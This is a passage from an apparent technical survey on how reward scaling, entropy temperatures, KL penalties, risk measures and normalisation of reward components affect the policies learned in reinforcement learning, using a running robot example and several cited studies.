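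*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), which trains a controller for an underwater vehicle, concludes that the reward scale needs no tuning when the algorithm adjusts the temperature automatically. This is correct for the optimal policy, but during training it holds only once the temperature has adjusted to the reward scale, because the algorithm changes the temperature in small steps from a starting value. If the designer multiplies the reward by 10 without changing that starting value, the policy will be too deterministic until the temperature has risen.

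The entropy target is also a fixed number, and it affects behaviour. Haarnoja and colleagues set it to minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for the running robot HalfCheetah. Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous, so the formula uses probability densities, which can exceed 1. A uniform choice from an interval of width w has an entropy of log w, so an entropy of −1 per dimension is as random as a uniform choice from an interval of width 0.37. The full action range, from −1 to 1, has a width of 2. How random a policy with a given target entropy is depends on the units of the actions. If the same actions were rescaled to run from −10 to 10, the same behaviour would have an entropy higher by log 10, or 2.3, in each dimension.

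Some implementations add a lower limit on the temperature, which makes the reward scale matter again. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) trains an underwater robot to follow a pipeline, with an entropy target of −1.8 and a temperature that cannot fall below 0.018. Suppose the policy would meet the target exactly at a temperature of 0.01. The limit then holds the temperature at 0.018, and the policy is more random than the target requires. If the designer multiplies the rewards by 10, the required temperature becomes 0.1, the limit no longer applies, and the policy becomes less random.

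Skalse and Abate prove that if a rule for turning rewards into policies is continuous and unaffected by positive scaling, it must give the same policy for every reward. Shrinking any reward gradually towards zero leaves its policy unchanged, because scaling does not affect the rule's output. By continuity, that policy must equal the policy for a reward of zero, which is the same whatever the starting reward.

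This result does not apply to ordinary optimal policies, which can jump when two values cross, or to a softmax with a fixed temperature, which depends on scale. It does not apply to automatic tuning either, because the policy jumps at zero. If the robot's values were 0.004, 0.005 and 0, the temperature would settle at 0.001, and the robot would still pick the moderate policy 73% of the time. Automatic tuning therefore gives differences that are mostly estimation error as much influence on behaviour as large, reliable ones.

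### KL penalties

People who fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning usually start from a model that already writes well, and they want to improve its responses without losing that ability. They therefore penalise the new policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses y that the new policy gives to a prompt x, of

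log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β is the KL coefficient. For a single prompt the objective is

Σ π(y|x) ( r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] ),

with the sum running over all possible responses. To find the best policy, define

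π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for the reward cancels the reference policy and turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimal policy.

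The reward appears in π\* only as r/β, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on π\* as dividing β by c. Suppose the reference policy gives a poor response 80% of the time and a good one 20% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the good response about 40% of the time. If the reward is ten times as large, or β is 0.1, that rises to 99.98%. With tiny rewards, it is close to the reference policy's 20%. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy is uniform, which is why tiny rewards led to uniform behaviour on Ant.

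Adding a term f(x) to the reward does not change the optimal policy if f(x) depends only on the prompt. It multiplies every exponential for that prompt by exp(f(x)/β) and Z(x) by the same factor, so the factors cancel. For example, every response to a difficult prompt could lose 3 points with no effect on the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. If the prompt is the starting state of a one-step task, adding f(x) is potential shaping again, with the final potential set to zero. Multiplying the reward is different, because r and 2r are not equivalent in this sense.

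Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, apply the formula to weighted sums. Suppose that someone has trained a separate policy π_k for each reward component, all with the same reference policy and the same β. The optimal policy for the weighted sum is then proportional to

π_ref × (π₁/π_ref)^w₁ × … × (π_K/π_ref)^w_K.

With a KL penalty, the reward weights act as exponents on probability ratios, so their overall size matters. Suppose a response is three times as likely under a policy trained for formality as under the reference policy, and twice as likely under one trained for brevity. Weights of (1, 1) multiply its reference probability by 3 × 2 = 6 before normalisation, weights of (2, 2) multiply it by 36, and weights of (0.5, 0.5) multiply it by about 2.4. Fixing one weight at 1 and making the weights sum to 1 therefore give different policies when β is fixed, although the choice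 makes no difference without a KL penalty.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with language models that they trained directly on the combined rewards. When the components were scores from learned reward models, the formula with unadjusted weights recovered between 78% and 108% of the gain in reward from direct training. When the components were simple measures of the text, such as readability or formality, the predicted policies stayed too close to the reference policy. Averaging components that largely disagree produces a combined reward with a small spread, so the formula predicts a small move, but the directly trained models moved about as far as if they had trained on a single component. Scaling up the exponents to allow for this raised the recovered share to between 83% and 100%.

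Their explanation is that the training methods in those experiments discard the scale of the reward. One was Direct Preference Optimization, which here learns from pairs of responses and uses the reward only to decide which of the two is better, so multiplying the reward by a positive constant changes nothing. The other was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) describes how GRPO divides by the spread of their rewards. The factoring test therefore has to start from the objective that the code optimises, including any normalisation, which may differ from the one in the paper's equations.

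### Constraints and measures of risk

Constraints other than the entropy target can also pass the test. Suppose that the robot maximises speed alone, subject to an average energy use of at most 3, and may choose its policy at random. Its best option is to pick the fast policy a quarter of the time and the moderate one otherwise, which uses exactly 3 units of energy and gives an average speed of 7.75. Multiplying the speed reward by 10 does not change this choice, because speed does not appear in the constraint. It does change how much extra reward one more unit of energy would allow. Going from moderate to fast gains 3 units of speed for 4 of energy, so the gain per unit of energy is 0.75 before scaling and 7.5 after. The value 0.75 is also the energy weight at which the original weighted sum rates fast and moderate equally.

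A limit on the reward itself does have to be scaled with the reward, just as an energy limit has to be converted when the unit changes from joules to kilojoules. If the designer requires a value of at least 4.5 under weights of (1, 1), only the moderate policy qualifies on its own. Under (10, 10), the fast policy's value is 40, so it would pass a limit left at 4.5. The designer has to raise the limit to 45 to keep the original requirement.

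Whether rescaling the rewards can change how a risk-sensitive objective ranks policies depends on how the objective measures risk. To choose between settings, Dierkes and colleagues score a policy by its mean result on the task minus the standard deviation of that result. Multiplying all results by a positive constant c multiplies both terms by c, so the ranking stays the same. Variance grows by c², so the ranking can change if the objective is the mean minus k times the variance. In the earlier example, the safe policy always returns 4 and the risky one returns 9 or 0 with equal probability, so the risky returns have a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 20.25. With k = 0.02, the risky policy wins with a score of about 4.1 against 4. If the returns are ten times as large, the risky policy scores 45 − 40.5 = 4.5 and loses to the safe policy, which scores 40. Dividing k by 10 restores the original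 ranking.

Exponential utility behaves similarly. It scores a policy by

U_λ = −(1/λ) log E[ exp(−λG) ],

where G is the return and a larger λ means a stronger aversion to risk. For a return that is certain, the score is the return itself. Multiplying every return by c gives

−(1/λ) log E[ exp(−λcG) ] = c U_cλ.

When the reward is multiplied by c, a factor of c comes out of the score, but the risk-aversion weight λ becomes cλ inside it, so scaling up the reward makes the agent more averse to risk. At λ = 0.01, the risky policy scores 4.40 and beats the safe one. With the same λ and returns ten times as large, the risky policy scores 35.2 and loses to the safe one, which scores 40. The designer has to divide λ by c to keep the original preferences.

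Entropy and KL divergence are computed from logarithms of probabilities, so they have no units. The temperature and the KL coefficient must therefore have the same units as the reward for the terms to be added, and they grow in proportion when the reward is scaled up. In exponential utility, λG must have no units, so λ has units of one divided by reward and shrinks as the reward is scaled up.

| Objective | What else to change when multiplying the reward by c | Does fixing one weight lose anything? |
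|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Nothing | No |
| Weighted sum plus an outside bonus or penalty | Multiply the bonus or penalty by c | Only if its size is fixed too |
| Return plus entropy bonus | Multiply the temperature by c | Only if the temperature is fixed too |
| Return with an entropy target | Nothing, or any lower limit on the temperature | No, unless there is such a limit |
| Reward minus KL penalty | Multiply the KL coefficient by c | Only if the coefficient is fixed too |
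| Return with a limit on a separate cost | Nothing | No |
| Any objective with a limit on the return itself | Multiply the limit by c | Only if the limit is fixed too |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | Nothing | No |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | Divide the multiple by c | Only if the multiple is fixed too |
| Exponential utility | Divide λ by c | Only if λ is fixed too |

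In general, a designer can fix one reference scale freely, but fixing a second number limits the possible behaviours. With an entropy bonus, the designer can fix either the temperature or one weight at 1 and search over the remaining numbers. Both searches cover the same policies. Fixing both the speed weight and the temperature at 1 rules out some of those policies. The robot then picks the moderate policy at most 95% of the time, at an energy weight of about 1.78, whereas it did so 99.995% of the time under weights of (10, 10).

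## Putting reward components on comparable scales

A component's effect on the choice between policies depends on its weight multiplied by how much the component differs between them, so knowing its units is not enough to interpret its weight. The robot's three policies differ by up to 10 in speed and up to 6 in energy. Under weights of (1, 1), speed can therefore contribute up to 10 to the difference in value between two policies, and energy up to 6.

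*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vacuuming robot. Its task reward might be the number of square feet cleaned, with penalties for power consumption in kilowatt-hours and for motor effort in newtons. Someone who wants the robot to put cleaning first can't choose suitable weights without knowing how large these numbers typically are, and usually finds the weights by trial and error. A common remedy is to normalise each component by dividing it by some measure of its size before weighting it.

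### Dividing a component is the same as changing its weight

Dividing component i by a positive number s_i amounts to a change of units. If the designer then gives it the weight w_i, its contribution to the reward is

w_i (r_i / s_i) = (w_i / s_i) r_i,

so the effective weight on the raw component is w_i/s_i. In the other direction, a raw weight of v_i is the same as a weight of v_i s_i on the normalised component.

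Take the robot's ranges, 10 for speed and 6 for energy, as the divisors. The original weights of (1, 1) become (10, 6) on the normalised components, because

10 × (speed/10) − 6 × (energy/6) = speed − energy,

and every policy keeps its value. If the designer instead sets both normalised weights to 1, the raw weights are 1/10 and 1/6. A unit of energy then counts for 10/6, or about 1.67, times as much as a unit of speed. The fast, moderate and idle policies have values of 0, 0.37 and 0. The fast policy ties with the idle one because it has the highest speed and the highest energy use, and the idle policy has the lowest of both. Equal weights on these normalised components therefore contain a value judgement, namely that going from the lowest speed to the highest is worth exactly as much as going from the highest energy use to the lowest.

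If the divisors are fixed, a search over normalised weights can find the same policies as a search over raw weights, because every set of raw weights has an equivalent normalised set. Normalising is still useful in practice because it makes weights near 1 a reasonable place to start. It doesn't remove the scale redundancy or the need to match the temperature to the overall size of the reward.

A range also depends on which policies the designer measured. Suppose the designer had also measured a sprint with a speed of 12 and an energy use of 30. The ranges would be 12 and 30, and equal normalised weights would mean a raw energy-to-speed weight ratio of 0.4. With a speed weight of 1 and an energy weight of 0.4, the fast policy has a value of 7.6, the moderate policy has 6.2, and the sprint and idle policies both have 0. The fast policy is now best only because the designer measured a gait that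 the robot should never use.

### Choosing the divisor

Recent multi-objective work has not settled on one way to choose the divisors. The table compares five.

| Divisor | What it needs | Effect of outliers | Effect of a nearly constant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physical reference | Knowledge of the task | None on the divisor | Keeps a small influence |
| Maximum minus minimum | The true range, or the extremes so far | One extreme value can make the component almost irrelevant | Tiny differences become large |
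| Standard deviation under a frozen policy | Many runs of a starting policy | Outliers in the sample lower the effective weight throughout training | High effective weight throughout training |
| Running standard deviation | Recent training data | Effective weight drops until the outlier is forgotten | Effective weight rises as the component settles |
| Standard deviation of the total | A separate advantage for each component | All components shrink together | Keeps a small influence |

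Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a physical reference when they train a simulated humanoid to run. The task reward is min(h/10, 1), where h is the speed in metres per second, so running at 10 metres per second earns 1. This reference may not suit the robot. If a robot never exceeds 1 metre per second, this component never exceeds 0.1. The cap at 1 is a separate, non-linear change, which removes any reason to run faster than 10 metres per second.

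Where no natural reference exists, a designer can choose scaling constants after a few trials. *MOON-RL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to search for good trade-offs between design objectives, takes this approach. Its constants are round numbers chosen to bring the objectives' ranges, as observed over a small set of feasible designs, to similar sizes. On one problem, the paper multiplies the first objective by 0.1 and the second by 20, so one unit of the second counts for as much as 200 units of the first. It uses the same factors to score the results.

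### Minimum and maximum

Min–max normalisation subtracts a component's minimum and divides by its range, so every value lies between 0 and 1. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which trains models on pairs of goals such as harmlessness and helpfulness, points out that this requires knowing each reward's range in advance. Its own method avoids this by using an S-shaped function to score each response against the rest of its batch. At its sharpest setting, the function keeps only the rank of each response, so a response that is slightly better than the next one gains as much as one that is far better. Min–max normalisation produced nearly the same trade-offs between goals, averaged over five training runs.

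Training code can also scale each reward component by the most extreme values seen so far. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *GraphAllocBench* for a set of resource-allocation problems modelled on running a city. They take zero as each objective's worst value and the highest value from any earlier run as its best. They acknowledge that training may become unstable when the agent finds a new best value, but report that the agent eventually learns. If the robot's highest speed so far rises from 7 to 10, the effective speed weight falls from 1/7 to 1/10, and the moderate policy's speed score drops from 1 to 0.7 even though its behaviour has not changed.

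An outlier can distort the scaling permanently, because a running maximum never decreases. If contact forces are normally between 0 and 10 and one bad fall produces a force of 1,000, the effective weight on force drops to a hundredth of its previous value and stays there. If a component hardly varies, its range is close to zero, and dividing by that range makes its effective weight very large. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) track both the running minimum and the running maximum in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, and add a small constant to the range to avoid dividing by zero.

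A single range for all policies can also be misleading. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy on recorded runs and then set its target to a normalised return of 1 on every component. With one range for all runs, a robot's target would be the highest speed and the lowest energy use at once. They therefore take each run's preferences between the components into account when normalising its returns.

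### Standard deviations from a frozen policy

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, train a language model to answer medical questions. Some of their reward components are rule checks that give 0 or 1, and others are unbounded scores from learned reward models. Before training begins, they run the starting model on a set of validation questions and record the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of each component. They then use

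(r_k − μ_k) / σ_k

for the whole of training, and cut off any result beyond a threshold such as −5 or 5. They chose to freeze the statistics because the model changes quickly early in training, and running statistics would change the objective along with it.

Freezing keeps the effective weights constant, but they depend on the starting model's behavior. If a rule check gives 1 with probability p, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If the starting model satisfies a rule half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the effective weight is 2. If it satisfies a rule 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the effective weight is about 10. An answer that satisfies the rarer rule would score about 9.9, so a threshold of 5 cuts its score roughly in half. If the starting model never satisfies the rule, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. If a component's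 typical score later rises by much more than five of the original standard deviations, the threshold reduces nearly every score to exactly 5, and the component no longer separates good answers from better ones.

Xu and colleagues kept the frozen normalisation and also tried to make all components contribute equally to the total reward. After each batch, their code lowered the weight of any component that contributed more than its share and raised the weights of the others. The model learned formatting quickly, so the weight on formatting fell and the weight on medical reasoning rose before the model could make use of the increase. Formatting then got worse, its weight went back up, and the cycle repeated.

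One study compared a scheme that makes reward components contribute equally with one that multiplies fixed base weights by several factors, one of which grows when a component is far below its target. Senior physicians compared the two models' answers to 100 hard questions without knowing which model had written them. They found 21 severe errors with equal contributions and 9 with the second scheme. This is evidence against forcing equal contributions, but not evidence for freezing the statistics, because both models used frozen ones.

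### Running statistics

Many implementations normalise rewards using running estimates of the mean and standard deviation. *K-Score* (2026) points out that the result then depends on arbitrary settings, such as how quickly old data loses influence, and that this becomes a problem when changes in the policy shift the rewards. It replaces the running averages with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy data, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. *K-Score* normalises a single signal, so its divisor changes only that signal's overall size. When each component has its own running divisor, the ratios between the effective weights change too.

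A component's effective weight is w_i/s_i, so it quadruples if the component's spread s_i falls to a quarter. Suppose the robot's training code divides each component's return by its standard deviation over recent runs, and both normalised weights are 1. While the robot uses its three policies equally often, the standard deviations are about 4.2 for speed and 2.5 for energy. The ratio of energy's effective weight to speed's is then 4.2/2.5 = 1.68, and the moderate policy is best.

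If the robot stops using the fast policy and picks the moderate one 90% of the time and the idle one 10%, the standard deviations fall to 2.1 for speed and 0.6 for energy, and their ratio rises to 3.5. At that ratio the moderate and idle policies have the same value, so the robot gains nothing by moving. If it drops the idle policy instead, the ratio becomes 0.75, and the fast and moderate policies tie.

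The same thing happens with any two remaining policies if one is faster and the other uses less energy, however often the robot uses each. With only two policies, the standard deviation of a component is proportional to the difference between the policies on that component. Dividing by it makes the gain in speed and the extra energy use the same size, so they cancel. The designer's weights stayed at (1, 1), but they were equivalent to a raw energy weight of 3.5 in one case and 0.75 in the other.

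*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves more generally that, in control tasks whose objectives have different spreads, normalising each objective separately preserves the chosen weights exactly only if all the weight is on one objective. Otherwise it replaces them with weights that depend on the current policy. The ratio between the spreads limits the size of the change, but the person choosing the weights can't see or control that ratio. Separate normalisation also changes how much the objectives count relative to a penalty for violating a constraint, much as rescaling the robot's reward changed the influence of an outside bonus.

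Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer meant by the weights. If they are prices per unit, like the mineral prices, a moving divisor makes them wrong. If they are meant to set each component's influence on learning, applying them to the raw components is the mistake, because a component with a large spread can dominate. *MO-GRPO* (2025) therefore normalises each component separately in group-based training.

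### One divisor for all components

Robot designers sometimes want to control the size of each update without changing the ratios between components. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, modify Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. Ordinary PPO implementations compute one advantage for the total reward and standardise it within each batch. Munn and colleagues estimate a separate advantage A_k for each component, with any weight already included, and use

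(A_k − mean of A_k) / standard deviation of (A₁ + … + A_K).

The method subtracts each component's own mean, then divides every component by the standard deviation of the total plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring that constant, the total then has a standard deviation of 1, and the components keep their relative sizes because they share the same divisor.

In a batch that contains each of the robot's three policies once, with raw weights of (1, 1), the average value is 3. The standard deviations are 5.1 for speed, 3.1 for energy and 2.6 for the total.

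| Policy | Value minus average | With one divisor | With separate divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| Moderate | 2 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Idle | −3 | −1.13 | −0.23 |

Using separate divisors moves the fast policy from above average to below average, so an update would tend to make it less likely instead of more likely. A single divisor changes only the size of the numbers.

Dividing every component by the standard deviation of the total reward preserves their ratios, so it does not correct a badly chosen weight or an error such as recording energy in the wrong unit. When the components nearly cancel in every sample, that standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it makes the separate components very large.

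Munn and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.6% over ordinary PPO on 13 simulated robot tasks. Their method differs mainly in that it adjusts conflicting updates from separate components and gives task rewards priority over penalties for effort or rough movement. Dividing every component by the same number can't explain the gain, because ordinary PPO also preserves the ratios between components when it standardises the total.

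### Subtracting a mean

Several of these procedures subtract a mean m_i before they divide. The component then contributes

w_i (r_i − m_i) / s_i = (w_i/s_i) r_i − w_i m_i/s_i.

The last term is constant as long as the mean and the divisor are fixed. Subtracting a constant once per episode is harmless, but subtracting it at every step can change the optimal policy when episodes differ in length. Xu and colleagues compare one total reward per answer during training, so subtracting the means does not change which answer scores higher.

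A time penalty of −1 per step has a mean of −1, so subtracting the mean leaves 0 at every step, and the agent no longer has any reason to finish quickly. A constant survival bonus disappears in the same way. Both have a standard deviation of zero, so they can't be divided by it and need a fixed reference value as the divisor instead.

Subtracting the mean can be harmful in less extreme cases too. Suppose a walking robot earns 0.5 per step on average for distance, and the code subtracts that 0.5. A robot that can only manage 0.3 per step now gets −0.2 for each step it stays upright, so falling over at once gives it a higher return than walking. Dividing the reward without subtracting a mean avoids this.

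For an objective that maximises whichever component is lowest, even a constant subtracted once per episode can change the optimal policy. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, explain the problem for language models with several reward models. If the formality scores lie between 0 and 1 and the brevity scores between 5 and 10, formality is always the lowest, and training ignores brevity. Before combining the rewards, they subtract from each one

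β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) ],

where β is the KL coefficient and the average is over the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. The average of exp(r/β) is then exactly 1 for every component, so no component can be above zero for every response or below zero for every response. The ranges therefore overlap. The subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, so it would not change the optimal policy for a weighted sum with a KL penalty. It also leaves the width of each range as it was, so formality scores would still vary by 1 and brevity scores by 5.

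### Limiting each component's influence

In 2020, Abdolmaleki and colleagues proposed doing without weights on the rewards. Their method, MO-MPO, learns a separate estimate Q_k(s, a) of the return from each objective. At each update it asks how the current policy should change if only objective k mattered, subject to a limit ε_k on the average KL divergence from the current policy. The answer is

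q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp( Q_k(s, a) / η_k ),

where the algorithm chooses the temperature η_k so that the change stays within the limit. It then trains a single new policy to imitate all of these distributions at once. An objective with a larger limit can change its distribution more, and so has more influence on the new policy.

If one objective's rewards are multiplied by 20, the estimates Q_k and the temperature that satisfies the same limit both become 20 times as large, so q_k is unchanged. Each objective has its own version of the automatic temperature tuning in Soft Actor-Critic, so changing one component's units no longer affects the others.

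Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on a single choice between three actions with two objectives. Each objective had its own best action, and the third action was a compromise. With comparable rewards, a weighted sum and MO-MPO gave similar policies. They then multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20. The weighted-sum policy switched to the first objective's best action, both under equal weights and under weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which were meant to favour the second objective. MO-MPO's policies did not change. The weighted-sum policy switched because, by the identity for effective weights, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on the new rewards are equivalent to weights of 2 and 0.9 on the old ones.

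They found the same pattern when they made the simulated humanoid's energy penalty ten times as large. The weighted-sum policies no longer earned a high task reward, but some of MO-MPO's still did. However, dividing the penalty weights by ten would have restored the original weighted-sum objective, so a weighted sum could still express the same preference. The test shows only that MO-MPO spares the designer from having to know each component's scale. On a harder task, in which a humanoid imitated recorded human movement, the weighted-sum policies covered a somewhat larger set of trade-offs than MO-MPO's.

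The limits have a similar redundancy. In a grid world where an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that similar ratios between the two limits gave similar policies, regardless of the limits' overall size. A designer could therefore remove the redundancy, at least approximately, by fixing one limit and varying the other. But the limits do not correspond directly to weights, so a designer who knows that each unit of energy used should be penalized exactly half as much as each unit of speed is rewarded has no direct way to specify that.

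*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) also avoids weights, but by training a language model to maximise one primary objective while keeping the others within limits. Each objective is the probability that people would prefer the model's response to a comparison response in some respect, so all the objectives lie between 0 and 1 and have no units to convert. However, these probabilities don't measure how much better the preferred response is. Limits on physical quantities can be harder to set. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that a designer may not know in advance how much motor effort a robot will need for its task.

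## Fixing one weight and searching over the others

A designer who keeps the weighted sum and fixes one of its n weights at 1 has n − 1 weights left to find, each expressed as a ratio to the fixed weight.

### Choosing the anchor and scoring the trials

The fixed weight should belong to a component that certainly matters and whose sign is known. For the robot, speed is a natural choice, because anyone training it wants it to move. With the speed weight fixed at 1, the energy weight is the amount of speed the designer would give up to save one unit of energy, so an energy weight of 0.5 means giving up half a unit of speed.

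The reward term whose weight is fixed must also affect the choice between policies. A potential-shaping term doesn't, and neither does a time penalty when every episode has the same length, so fixing the weight of either one at 1 leaves the scale redundancy among the other weights.

With a speed weight of 1 and an energy weight of e, the robot's fast, moderate and idle policies have values of

10 − 6e, 7 − 2e and 0.

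The fast and moderate policies tie when 10 − 6e = 7 − 2e, which gives e = 0.75. The moderate and idle policies tie when 7 − 2e = 0, which gives e = 3.5. The fast policy is best below 0.75, the moderate one from 0.75 to 3.5, and the idle one above 3.5. The search only has to find a weight in the right interval. In a real task, the designer has to train a new policy for each energy weight because there is no list of policies to start from.

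The designer then needs to compare the trained policies using a measure that doesn't depend on the weights. The weighted return won't work, because the best policy's value is 7 at an energy weight of 0.5, 5 at 1 and 0 at 4. Picking the highest return would push the energy weight towards zero, whatever the designer wanted. Dierkes and colleagues score their walking robots by distance travelled and their lunar lander by how soon it lands.

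Component returns from saved runs can rule out some weights before training. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They give the answer score a weight of 1 and a bonus for finding the supporting evidence a weight of 0.25. On saved runs, this weight preserved most of the ranking by answer score. The answer score and the unweighted bonus both lie between 0 and 1, so the bonus can reverse the order of two runs only if their answer scores differ by less than 0.25. Training with the bonus raised the average answer score from 51.3 to 52.6 (out of 100). They used 0.25 throughout, so a different weight might do better.

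A designer can also narrow the range of ratios by answering questions about preferences. Preferring the moderate policy to the fast one implies an energy weight above 0.75, and preferring it to the idle one implies a weight below 3.5. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, extend this to any number of components. Each answer cuts the space of weights along a plane through the origin, because rescaling the weights can't change which run scores higher. Their method generates pairs of hypothetical runs so that each answer removes a large part of the remaining region, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of components. However, the removals are permanent, so one mistaken answer can exclude the right weights.

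### Counting the saving

Trying every combination of ten values for each of four weights means testing 10,000 settings. Fixing one weight reduces this to 1,000. For the table-wiping robot, Dierkes and colleagues' search completed the equivalent of 80 full training runs in about 120 hours. At that rate, training once at each of 1,000 settings would take about two months, and 10,000 would take about 20 months.

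The number of exact repeats among the 10,000 settings depends on the values in the grid. Two weights that each take whole numbers from 1 to 10 give 100 settings but only 63 distinct ratios. Equal weights appear ten times, from (1, 1) to (10, 10). If the ten values are instead powers of two, from 1 to 512, the 100 settings contain only 19 distinct ratios.

With four weights, exact repeats are rarer. The whole-number grid has 9,279 distinct sets of ratios among its 10,000 settings, and the power-of-two grid has 3,439. Many of the 9,279 are nearly the same, such as (8, 8, 8, 9) and (9, 9, 9, 10). Fixing one weight on the whole-number grid therefore removes the repeats and also replaces a dense, uneven set of ratios with 1,000 that the designer can choose.

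Random and model-based searches almost never try exact repeats, but they still have to explore the extra dimension. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, tuned a reward for choosing the quality of Facebook videos:

r = w_b b^v_b − w_d d^v_d + w_c s.

Here b is the bitrate, d is the time the video stalls, and s is 1 if it stalls and 0 otherwise. They searched over all three weights and both exponents with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings. They wanted settings that improved video quality without increasing stalls by more than 5%. The search started from 64 random settings and found the region with the best trade-offs within three rounds.

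Mao and colleagues could have fixed one of the three weights without losing any optimal policy. This does not apply to the exponents, because changing them changes the shape of the reward. Leaving the third weight free may still have affected training, since multiplying all three weights by c in their update rule has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by c. In a live test with more than 30 million viewing sessions, the resulting system raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%.

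A search grid can contain more than one redundancy. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, study a small grid world in which an agent has to keep itself fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward at each step is one of four numbers, depending on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, and each number is chosen from nine values between −1 and 1. The rewards (−0.1, −0.1, 1, 1) and (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5) differ only by positive scaling, so they have the same optimal policies. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, adding a constant to all four numbers doesn't change the optimal policies either, so (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) is equivalent to (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) in this respect. A designer who cared only about optimal policies could fix two of the four numbers if they knew the order of those two.

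### Weights that sum to one and weights of unit length

Besides fixing one weight or making non-negative weights sum to one, a designer can give the weights unit length, which requires

w₁² + … + w_n² = 1.

For example, rescaling the weights (3, 1) gives (1, 0.33) if the first weight is fixed at 1, (0.75, 0.25) if the weights must sum to 1, and about (0.95, 0.32) if the weight vector must have unit length. The three rules handle zeros and signs differently.

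| Rule | Which weights can be zero | Which weights can be negative | Range of each searched weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight fixed at 1 | Any except the anchor | Any except the anchor | Unlimited |
| Non-negative, sum to one | Any, but not all | None | 0 to 1 |
| Unit length | Any, but not all | Any | −1 to 1 |

The sum-to-one rule doesn't work if weights can be negative. Weights of (1, −1) sum to zero, so they can't be divided by their sum. Weights of (1, −2) sum to −1, and dividing by −1 reverses the ranking of policies. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids both problems.

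Shi and Knox treat each set of weights as a point on a sphere of radius 1, which allows any combination of signs. To simplify the computation, they start from a cube in which every weight lies between 0 and 1. This rules out negative weights, so they recommend a range from −1 to 1 for designers who need them.

The rules also suggest different ways of drawing weights at random. Suppose that two weights sum to one and the designer draws the energy weight u uniformly between 0 and 1. The ratio of energy weight to speed weight is r = u/(1 − u). It is below any given x with probability x/(1 + x), so its density is

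1/(1 + r)².

Half the draws have a ratio below 1, and one in eleven has a ratio above 10. For non-negative weights of unit length, drawing the angle uniformly gives the ratio r a density of 2/(π(1 + r²)), and about one draw in sixteen has a ratio above 10. The next table shows how often each method would pick weights that make each of the robot's policies optimal.

| How the designer draws the weights | Fast | Moderate | Idle |
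|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to one, uniform | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Unit length, uniform angle | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Speed weight 1, energy weight uniform from 0 to 10 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 65% |
| Energy weight 1, speed weight uniform from 0 to 10 | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| Speed weight 1, energy weight log-uniform from 0.1 to 10 | 44% | 33% | 23% |

These percentages depend on the units. If the robot recorded energy in a unit a thousandth of the size, the readings would be a thousand times as large and the switching ratios would fall to 0.00075 and 0.0035. The idle policy would then be best for more than 99% of weights drawn uniformly from those that sum to one. This is a practical reason to put the components on comparable scales before the search.

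### Searching on a logarithmic scale

With a uniform search from 0 to 10, the idle policy is best in 65% of draws if speed is the anchor and in 3% if energy is. A logarithmic search removes this difference because it spaces the trials by equal factors. If the ratio of energy to speed runs from 0.1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, so does the ratio of speed to energy.

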